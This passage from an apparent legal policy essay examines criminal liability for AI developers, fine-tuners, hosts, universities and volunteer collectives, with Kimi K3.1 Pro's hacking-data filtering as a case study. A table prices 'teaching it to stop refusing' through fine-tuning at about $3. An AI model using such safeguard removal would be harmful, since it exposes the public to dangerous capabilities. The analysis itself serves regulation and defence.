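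Outside testers can help if they get access before the weights are published. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, through its own services on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before then, the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found them significantly below those of the leading models. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have held the weights back, though eleven days is a short time to test a model that outsiders can later alter.

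Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Ordinary safeguards teach a model not to use what it knows, so further training can undo them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data were more resistant to attack than the alternatives in all but one case. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile training, and harmless further training did not restore the dangerous knowledge.

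Those limits are low for a well-funded attacker. By the usual formula, training a trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.8×10^21 operations. Firm C used 10^23 on its fine-tuning, roughly 55 times as much. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited evidence that filtering makes open models more robust against misuse, but described the available techniques as immature overall.

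Staged access means opening a model to more people step by step. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps on 23 October 2026 and, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days it could watch how customers used the model and fix problems. Few attackers would reveal themselves in that time if they knew they could soon have a private copy, so the delay is mainly useful for testing. A longer delay would cost a company little while it was selling access to the hosted version. Collective D sells nothing, but it could give copies to a few trusted testers first.

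Developers can also attach conditions to a release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes model cards, which inform users about a model, from policies that list forbidden uses and licences that make the rules legally binding. Such conditions can influence an honest company that builds on the model, but they will not stop somebody planning a crime. In court, they might be as weak a defence as the laminated card on Skansen's wall.

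### What Kimi K3.1 Pro shows about filtering

Moonshot's October release is the most useful recent example because the company measured the effect of its precaution. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in its general data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

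Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

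Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3. With it, the score rose by 47.7 points, so the precaution prevented about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which filtering doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks. Either way, anyone can now download a model that solves about four out of five of these tasks.

Filtering may have had so little effect because it came late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and Moonshot removed material only from that later stage, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* experiments filtered the data from the beginning. The released model's 81% also predates any changes by outsiders. Someone with enough computing power could train it on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and the 90.5% version gives a rough idea of how high it might then score. A court assessing an open release should pay more attention to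 the higher figure.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Such a rule gives defenders some time to use equally strong tools on their own software before the weights are released, but the permitted level of capability rises whenever a competitor releases something better. At the pace METR reported in November for software tasks, the length of task that models can complete takes more than three months to double.

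If Moonshot had to defend this release under a failure-to-prevent offence, it would have a much better record than Skansen had. It identified a specific risk, acted on it, measured the results and published them, though they were not especially flattering. But the filtered model still beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a coding test, by 65.7% to 58.2%. A prosecutor could therefore ask why Moonshot had not filtered more, and a jury could find that it had followed a careful process and still released something too dangerous.

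### Meta's argument from lack of control

Meta, which has published open-weight models, also told the Italian Parliament that the draft's clause on altering high-risk systems would oblige developers to prevent alterations after putting a system on the market. It called this technically impossible once downstream users have the system. Developers could then face criminal liability for changes made by strangers over whom they have no operational control, contrary to the principle that criminal responsibility is personal.

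Meta is right that developers lose control over access, monitoring and safeguards once they release a model's weights. Baptista reports the same, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open weights come with "no undo button". Meta's reading of the draft is more doubtful. The clause on alteration punishes the person who makes the change. The duty to take precautions against alterations comes from the clause on omitted measures, which also covers design, training and placing on the market, stages at which the developer still has full control.

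The stronger reply is that the developer chose to publish, knowing that it would permanently give up the power to monitor and withdraw the model. It could have kept the model on its own servers, published a weaker version, or waited. A company cannot fairly rely on its inability to recall a product if it chose the one method of distribution that makes recall impossible. The developer's lack of control should therefore count in its favour for what happens after release, but the control it had beforehand should count against it when judging its decision to publish.

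This reply doesn't apply to stolen weights, where the relevant question is how well the developer protected them. It is also unfair to a developer whose tests were thorough for their time but whose model turned out, two years later, to have an ability that nobody could have found at release. The court should judge the procedures by the methods available then. Otherwise a developer that published weights would face a risk that grew every year and that it couldn't reduce.

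Meta could also answer that, for some models, the reply turns a duty to take care into a ban. If testing shows that Lab A's model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon even after filtering, no precaution short of keeping the weights private is likely to be adequate. That result is defensible, but developers should know it before they face a jury. A regulator could issue a notice forbidding publication, which the developer could appeal, as with the notices for models that fail capability evaluations. In the United States, such a power might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

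### The benefits of openness and the gap behind closed models

In summer 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in favour of open weights. According to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), they argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. For example, a hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company. Many firms can host the same model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) notes that competition among them pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Moonshot says teams could use its model to check old software that seldom gets a security review.

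A procedures defence can count these benefits when deciding whether a developer's procedures were "reasonable", but a jury hearing about one terrible crime may give them little weight, so the statute could direct the court to consider them. The statute should also avoid treating open models as a single category. *Beyond the Binary* found that the ten most downloaded differ greatly in abilities and risks. Collective D's model used 1/200 as much compute as Lab A's, so a short written assessment before release should be enough unless its tests showed something unusual.

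The more capable open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore give only a few months' protection before people can download a similar model without them, though companies can use that time to fix their software. The narrowing gap also helps a defendant argue that somebody else would soon have published an equally capable model, but a criminal court should give that argument little weight when the defendant is the one who published the model.

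### Developers abroad

The developer of an open-weight model would often be a foreign company. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An offence with the same reach as section 7 of the Bribery Act, which covers foreign companies that do some business in the UK, might cover the Chinese developer Moonshot if it sold access to British customers, but probably not if it only put files on the internet. Even after a conviction, a British court would struggle to collect a fine in Beijing or to order changes to the company's procedures.

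A national offence would weigh most heavily on domestic developers. If it persuaded a domestic lab to keep its weights private, users who wanted an open model could turn to a foreign one with weaker safeguards, so the law would reduce risk by less than it appeared to. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American labs cooperate on security without breaching antitrust law if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Both proposals would increase the supply of safer open models, which a criminal offence cannot do.

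Foreign governments may also act. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict those of AI tools that find software flaws. Whether Chinese officials would apply such rules to published weights is a separate matter. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control, but only at the right chokepoints.

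For a foreign model, a criminal offence can most easily reach the company that hosts it for domestic customers. Models of nearly 3 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, are too large for ordinary computers, so most people will use them through a host. The host can screen requests, ban users and withdraw its own copy, powers the developer gave up by releasing the weights. Slabe's offence would not cover the host, because it requires the defendant to have both developed and deployed the system. A legislature could extend the offence to large commercial hosts and judge them only on the controls they have. Attackers with their own hardware would remain out of reach, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that, for the largest models, these are mainly well-resourced groups.

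## Companies that fine-tune another developer's model

A fine-tuner trains another developer's model further before using or selling it, so both companies have shaped the result. If the model causes serious harm, the original developer can say that it never released that version, and the fine-tuner can say that it added very little. A failure-to-prevent offence therefore needs a rule for dividing the duty to prevent harm between them. The EU divides duties mainly by training compute, while the American laws leave it unclear whose compute counts. In Italy, deliberately altering a high-risk system is a separate crime.

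### The European one-third rule

Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Firm C adapted a model trained with 2×10^25 operations, so its threshold is about 6.7×10^24. The modification used 10^23 operations, about 1/67 of the threshold, so Firm C normally does not become a provider.

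The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a model on the same extra data takes more compute when the model has more parameters. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present.

A fine-tuner that does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

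| Original model | One third of its compute | Substitute if the fine-tuner cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Collective D's (10^24) | 3.3×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| The model Firm C adapted (2×10^25) | 6.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Lab A's (2×10^26) | 6.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Company B's (10^27) | 3.3×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |

In all four cases, the threshold is lower when the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If Firm C had used its 10^23 operations to fine-tune Collective D's model, it would be well below the one-third threshold, provided it knew the model's training compute. If it had no way to estimate that figure, it would be at three times the substitute threshold. A volunteer group can therefore spare companies that build on its model some legal trouble by publishing the model's training compute.

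A company that becomes a provider by modifying another developer's model is responsible only for its modification. It has to document its changes and new data, and its copyright policy and training summary only need to cover the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company takes on the extra duties for such models, including evaluation. It is hard to see how a company could evaluate its modification separately from the original model.

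The Commission moves these duties because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

### Gaps below the line

Neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a modified model when the modification falls below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider stays responsible, even though modifiers have no duty to tell it what they changed. This may not hold if the modifier sells the model under its own name, as many companies would.

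The guidelines also leave open whether a company's successive modifications are counted together, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Even if each company did, three companies in turn could each add 30% of the original training compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

Another gap can arise when a model's original training and later modification together exceed the EU's systemic-risk compute threshold. Anyone who builds a new model on existing weights has to count the compute that went into them. If the original took 9×10^24 operations and a modifier added 4×10^24, the modifier would be the provider of a model at 1.3×10^25, above the threshold. If it added only 2×10^24, the total would still exceed the threshold, but the modifier would normally not be a provider and the original developer might never hear of the change. According to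 the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the 2025 draft could have covered a modifier that knew, or should have known, that the combined total exceeded the threshold.

The original developer's licence can matter more than any of these figures. If the developer first supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. Firm C could then have to meet all the systemic-risk duties for a model it had barely changed.

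The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test itself, not as a sign of significant change. The difference matters when a company strips out a model's safeguards, which might significantly change the systemic risk while using almost no compute. A criminal statute would have to choose between the two readings.

### Whose compute reaches 10^26?

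California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If different companies do the training and the fine-tuning, the result could be a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose a lab publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. The total of 1.1×10^26 exceeds the law's 10^26 threshold, so the model may count as a frontier model. But the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold, and neither company has.

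*California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, recommends that companies list every model they have trained or fine-tuned and estimate the cumulative compute. That is prudent, but it does not settle whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model should include the compute that developer used.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lacks the words "has used, or intends to use". It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough compute. If a court counted the original run towards a fine-tuner's total, Firm C would become a frontier developer by using 10^23 operations on Lab A's model, 1/2,000 of what Lab A had used. It would then have the reporting duties of the lowest tier. If the court counted only the fine-tuner's own compute, which seems the more natural reading, the company that took a model from 9×10^25 to 1.1×10^26 operations would have no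 duties under the Act. A better rule would use the combined total to decide whether the law covers the model, and then hold each company responsible for its own work.

The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition makes sense as a trigger for a new report, but it fits badly in the compute count, where the bill also uses the term, because releasing weights takes no training. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might also fall outside the definition if the company kept offering the model in the same way. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria.

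SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks when a modification is big enough to need a new report. Lab A must also report on substantially modified models but does not need a framework, so it would have to work out for itself which modifications count.

Under the final version of SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have become a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to Pistillo and Villalobos's summary. Unmodified copies and copies with less fine-tuning would have been "covered model derivatives", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm. Unlike the EU guidelines, the bill therefore specified who was responsible for models below that threshold.

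The 3×10^25 threshold was the same for every model. It equals 15% of Lab A's training compute but only 3% of Company B's, so a modest change to a very large model could have crossed it. Legislators had also considered changes that take little training. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined "post-training modification" to include removing safeguards against hazardous misuse.

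### High-risk systems and the crime of altering them

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, unlike its rules for models, do not depend on compute. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Once another company becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that version. It must still share information and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

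If Firm C sold a general document assistant and a hospital adapted it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no further training. This test suits a failure-to-prevent offence better than the one-third rule because it depends on what the change does.

Italy's Article 437-bis goes further and punishes anyone who alters how a high-risk system works and so creates a concrete danger. Rinaldini reports that the government intended this to cover active manipulation from outside, which the offence of omitting safety measures would miss. Prosecutors must prove intent, whereas gross negligence is enough for a developer's omission. In the June draft, the sentence was two to six years for endangering an individual and three to ten for endangering public safety or the security of the State. The published decree may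 set these ranges differently, as it appears to for omissions.

Suppose Firm C sells software that helps control a water supply, and a contractor at the water company deliberately disables the software's alarm limits. If this endangers people, the contractor commits the alteration offence. Firm C could also be charged with the omission offence if it had been grossly negligent in protecting the software against such changes. If Firm C accidentally weakened the alarms itself during an update, only the omission offence would apply.

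Neither offence covers a company that removes the refusals from a general-purpose model that is not part of a high-risk system. A failure-to-prevent offence aimed at catastrophic misuse would need to cover this case.

### Cheap changes and expensive ones

The table compares three changes to the model that Firm C adapted, assuming the model has 500 billion parameters. The costs are based on the same chips, 50% utilisation and $2 hourly rent as the earlier estimates for Lab A. The first change is to train the model on a million tokens of examples in which it answers dangerous requests.

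| Change | Operations | Chip rental | Over the one-third line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching it to stop refusing | 3×10^18 | About $3 | No |
| Firm C's training on invoices | 10^23 | About $110,000 | No |
| Improving its legal vocabulary in several languages | 7×10^24 | About $8 million | Yes |

The cheapest change could be the most dangerous, because it gives users access to abilities the model already has. The language training would bring systemic-risk duties even though it might add no danger.

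Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because a model's general performance rises by about 2% at around that point. For the model Firm C adapted, 15% would be 3×10^24 operations, thirty times what Firm C used. But they also show that test scores changed in three families of models after fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute, and they note that the effect can be significant on narrow tasks. Offences about weapons or hacking would often concern narrow abilities of this kind.

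Compute may still be a reasonable guide to how much new documentation a company should write. But a court deciding whether a fine-tuner had adequate procedures should look at how the fine-tuning affected the model's abilities and safeguards.

### What Firm C should check

Firm C's most important procedure would be to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning. Suppose it sends 400 dangerous requests to each version, and the original answers 8 while the fine-tuned model answers 40. That increase is far too large to be chance, and Firm C should restore the refusals before releasing the model. With only 50 requests, the same rates would give one answer before and five after. An increase at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The larger test costs little more because software can send the requests and sort most of the answers.

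Refusal tests do not show what the model has learned. If Firm C fine-tuned the model only on invoices, a brief check for dangerous abilities should be enough. If it used security code, it would need to test the model's hacking ability properly, because the original developer's results would not cover the effects of the new training.

The firm should also limit how people use its product. An invoice tool can reject everything except invoices, and Firm C can keep the modified weights on its own servers. Publishing the weights would call for more thorough tests.

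Firm C could reasonably rely on the original developer for some things:

| Matter | Original developer | Firm C |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities of the released model | Tests for them and shares the results | Relies on the results unless it has reason to doubt them |
| Abilities in the subject of the new training | Considers changes it can foresee | Tests for them |
| Refusals after the change | Warns that training can weaken them | Tests and restores them |
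| Faults found after release | Announces them and offers a correction | Installs it or withdraws the product |

Whether Firm C can rely on the developer should depend on evidence about the version of the model that Firm C uses. A general statement that the developer takes safety seriously would not be enough, and neither would a good test result if Firm C had already seen the model behave dangerously.

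The EU's documentation rules entitle Firm C to some of the information it needs. According to the European Commission's FAQ, model providers must tell companies that build on their models about intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. The developer of the model that Firm C adapted must give Firm C this information, but Collective D would probably be exempt. If Firm C were considering the collective's model, it would have to find out more for itself or choose a better-documented one.

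Firm C could rely on Company B, the original developer, for much more if it fine-tuned the model through Company B's online service. If Company B kept the weights, it could screen Firm C's training data and test the fine-tuned model before making it available. If Firm C downloaded the weights, only Firm C could run these checks. The Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model.

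Contracts can fill some of the gaps. Orrick recommends that original providers require licensees to report modifications, accept audits and limit the changes they make. With sixty staff, Lab A could not audit a thousand fine-tuners, but it could ask each for a one-page form with its before-and-after results, and audit those working on biology or hacking. Orrick also suggests making the modifier repay any regulatory fine it causes. Lab A could recover little this way from Firm C, which has $2 million of revenue, and courts often refuse to enforce a promise to pay somebody else's criminal fine.

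An open-source developer could lose its exemption under the AI Act by adding reporting and audit terms to its licence, because the exemption requires a licence that lets people modify the model without restrictions. The Commission does accept proportionate, safety-oriented limits on dangerous uses. Developers of models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, so they could add reporting terms freely.

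If harm still occurred, the court should judge each company by its own procedures and could convict both. Suppose the original developer knew that ordinary business training often weakened its model's refusals but told nobody. Firm C's test of 50 requests might then look reasonable for a twelve-person company, while the original developer would struggle to defend its silence. If the developer had instead published a clear warning and 400 free test requests, Firm C would have little excuse for not using them.

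## Universities, nonprofits and open-source collectives

Firm C and its supplier are both companies, so a prosecutor knows whom to charge. A university or charity may fall outside a statute's definition of an organisation, and a group of volunteers may have no legal existence. AI laws complicate this further by exempting some research.

### Which bodies can commit the offence

Section 7 of the Bribery Act applies to a "relevant commercial organisation", which the statutory text, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, defines as an incorporated body or a partnership that carries on a business. According to *The Bribery Act 2010 Guidance*, an incorporated body with charitable or educational aims, or even purely public functions, comes within section 7 if it engages in commercial activities, whatever it does with the profits. A university that sells research to companies would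 probably qualify, but a charity that is funded by donations and gives its model away might not.

The fraud offence does not require an organisation to carry on a business. It covers large bodies incorporated by any means, including Royal Charter and statute, according to the Home Office's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024). Many British universities were created in one of these two ways. Kassem and Wills (2026), in *Fraud risk and the failure to prevent fraud offence*, write that people have rarely thought of universities as a corporate fraud risk. The offence does not cover unincorporated organisations other than partnerships, so a charity that exists only as a trust with individual trustees is outside it, however large it is.

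The American sentencing guidelines have the broadest definition of an organisation, covering any "person other than an individual", including unions, trusts, governments and unincorporated groups. But they only govern sentencing, so the law that creates an offence still determines who can commit it. Italy's Decree 231 covers associations without legal personality but excludes the State, local authorities and other public bodies that carry on no economic activity. An Italian state university would probably be exempt, but a private one would not. The state university's engineers could still be liable, because Article 437-bis applies to anyone.

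| | University | Incorporated charity that does not trade | Collective D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery Act, section 7 | Yes, if it trades | Probably not | Probably not |
| UK fraud offence | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | No |
| US sentencing guidelines | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Italy's Decree 231 | Private: yes. State: probably not | Yes | Possibly |

Collective D could become a partnership by accident, and section 7 would then apply to it. Under the Partnership Act 1890, people who carry on a business together with a view to profit are partners, even if they never sign anything. The volunteers might therefore become partners if they sold technical support for their model and shared the income.

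### Research exemptions in AI laws

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains this exemption, also exempts Empire AI, whether or not it is doing research. Governor Kathy Hochul launched Empire AI in 2024 as a partnership of public and private universities to build a shared computing centre in Buffalo. The state owns the centre, and a not-for-profit corporation runs it.

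Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no equivalent exemption for universities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research, but it does not exempt a university that trains a frontier model there.

The EU AI Act bases its research exemptions on purpose rather than the type of organisation, so a company's laboratory can qualify as easily as a university's. The Act does not apply to models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

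These exemptions make little difference while the threshold is 10^26 operations. At the chip prices used earlier for Lab A, a training run of that size costs about $113 million, more than almost any university could spend on one model. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.1 million, which a large research grant could cover. A run at 10^23, the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order, costs about $110,000. Academic and nonprofit laboratories already work above that level. Evo 2, a genome model that the nonprofit Arc Institute built with university partners, took about 2×10^24 operations. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, a precaution that a court could reasonably expect of a university too.

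### The campaign over the New York bill

The AI Alliance, whose members include New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and several other universities as well as Meta, IBM and other technology companies, campaigned against the RAISE Act. Its advertisements began on 23 November 2025 and warned that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported for The Verge that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the advertisements, which may have reached more than two million people.

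Universities opposed the bill even though it already exempted their academic research, possibly because they feared losing access to open models. In a June 2025 letter on behalf of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, the AI Alliance (2025) called the bill's obligations "unworkable". It predicted that leading developers would stop publishing open models in New York, which would hurt start-ups that build on them. Academics could be hurt too, despite their exemption, because they often cannot afford to train a large model and need downloadable weights.

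That concern is legitimate, but there is little evidence that the universities shared it. Field asked them whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern University replied, and it gave no comment before publication. A university can belong to an alliance without approving its campaign. Some members also had ties to AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had given 50,000 Northeastern students and staff access to its Claude model, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sat on OpenAI's board. Such ties are a reason to ask whose views an industry group represents when it invokes academic research, though they do not prove that any company bought a university's support.

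Hochul's proposed replacement text was nearly identical to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in. The bill lost the clause closest to a duty to prevent harm, which had barred developers from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Alliance's advertisements probably had a small influence, since the San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign across both coasts.

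Two of the Alliance's members, Cornell and New York University, also belong to Empire AI (2025), which the final law exempts. Their membership does not show that either university asked for the exemption. But an outright exemption for a named body is hard to justify on safety grounds, because it would still apply if the consortium trained a model as powerful as Company B's.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

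The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would create civil liability without fault, so a developer could not defend itself by proving that its procedures were adequate. Under the bill, catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable harm of this kind for five years after release.

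*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, lists "university researchers" among those who would not be liable. The bill's exemption is narrower. It covers an accredited institution of higher education only if the institution "is not the same person" as a frontier developer that helped to produce the model. A university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and kept control of it would be such a developer and lose the exemption. A university that only used or lightly adapted somebody else's model would keep the exemption, but it would not be liable even without it, because the bill makes only frontier developers liable.

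The exemption therefore has almost no effect. That may be the right result, since a disaster harms its victims just as much when the model came from a university. The difference between the summary and the text would matter more in a criminal statute, because a university might rely on the summary when deciding what to train.

### Who answers for Collective D

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, while it still had no legal entity of its own. Its organisers formed a nonprofit in 2023. If someone had misused the model in 2022, a prosecutor relying on section 7 would have had no organisation to charge, but would now find a corporation with directors and accounts.

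Collective D is still at the first stage, and a legislature has several possible targets.

An offence that applied to "any person" could cover Collective D itself, because "person" in a British Act normally includes unincorporated bodies, according to a footnote in the 2011 bribery guidance. New York's definition expressly includes a "group of persons acting in concert", though the collective's model is 100 times too small for that law to apply. Even if the collective were liable, it has no funds to pay a fine.

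**Individual volunteers.** In *R v L* (2008), heating oil from a golf club with about 900 members leaked into a watercourse, and prosecutors charged two of its officers instead of the club. The Court of Appeal held that prosecutors could have charged the club, but that its members could also be liable. If an AI offence worked this way, a volunteer who corrected a spelling mistake in Collective D's documentation might face the same charge as the person who published the weights. A statute should limit individual liability to people who could have stopped the release, and require at least gross negligence, as Italy does for omissions.

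A **fiscal sponsor** is a charity that holds money and signs contracts for projects that have no legal form. In one common arrangement, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, which would then be the natural defendant. In another, the sponsor only passes on grants. Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the money. If Collective D's $1.1 million of computing came through a sponsor that kept 10%, the sponsor would have $110,000, enough to pay for some testing. If a cloud company donated the chips directly, the sponsor might have neither the money nor any say in the release.

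Hosting platforms can remove a model's weights, but they cannot realistically test every model that people upload. Requiring them to take a model down promptly after a regulator's notice would be reasonable. Making them liable for failing to foresee the danger would push them to refuse anything from a group they did not know, which would hurt harmless projects most.

The supplier of the computing power is easier to find than any of these developers, because even when volunteers write the code for free, someone has to provide a million dollars' worth of computing. CoreWeave, a cloud company, did this for GPT-NeoX-20B. The law could require the supplier of a large donated run to obtain the name of a responsible person and a short danger assessment before training starts. This would give prosecutors someone to question without making the supplier criminally liable for harm the model later caused.

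Sometimes nobody would be held responsible for the harm, because the volunteers might use pseudonyms and live in a dozen countries. A legislature could accept this for a model like Collective D's, which is far behind the leading systems, but it should avoid giving capable groups a reason to stay informal. If only incorporated bodies can commit the offence, volunteers face less legal risk without a company. Extending the offence to informal groups and their leaders would make forming a nonprofit attractive, because a nonprofit can hold insurance, keep records and take responsibility.

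### Exempting the body or the activity

An exemption based on status, such as a university's accreditation, is easy to check, but it treats people doing the same work differently. New York's exemption covers only universities in the state, although the Act can apply to models developed elsewhere that operate there. A New Jersey university or a nonprofit like EleutherAI would owe duties that a New York university would not.

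An exemption based on activity treats all research alike, but research can be dangerous in itself. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came mainly from an OpenAI research model. A failure-to-prevent offence that exempted all research would not have covered that incident, and it would have let Company B exempt its riskiest internal work by calling it science.

New York combines the two approaches, but the difficulty is then deciding what counts as "academic research", which the Act does not define. Suppose Company B pays for a professor's project, supplies the chips and receives the model a year before anyone else. The professor may publish a paper on it, but the company has obtained a commercial model. A court could ask who chose the goal, who may use the weights and who decides on release. Publishing weights is a harder case because it is normal academic practice but cannot be undone.

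The Act also leaves a gap for spin-outs. Suppose a New York university trains a frontier model as academic research and sells it to a professor's start-up. The university is exempt, and on a literal reading the start-up is not a frontier developer either, because it did not train the model. An early 2025 text of the bill, on the New York State Senate website, closed this gap by treating anyone who acquired full rights in a model as its developer. The amended Act has no such clause, but a criminal statute should include one.

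A better exemption would spare researchers the paperwork while a model stays inside the research group, and end when they publish the weights, sell access or transfer the model. The duty to keep a dangerous model contained would apply throughout. Most academic projects would have to do almost nothing to comply, because their models are weak.

Nonprofits that control frontier laboratories need separate treatment. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial company's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, could appoint the company's board and kept a safety committee that could halt a release. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers a parent only if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over matters such as training and release, so a foundation that intervened once a year would probably fall outside it. That wording protects charities that merely hold shares, but it gives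 parents a reason to stay out of safety decisions. A failure-to-prevent offence could instead cover any parent that had the power to stop the release, with a defence if it proves that it used reasonable procedures to decide when to do so.
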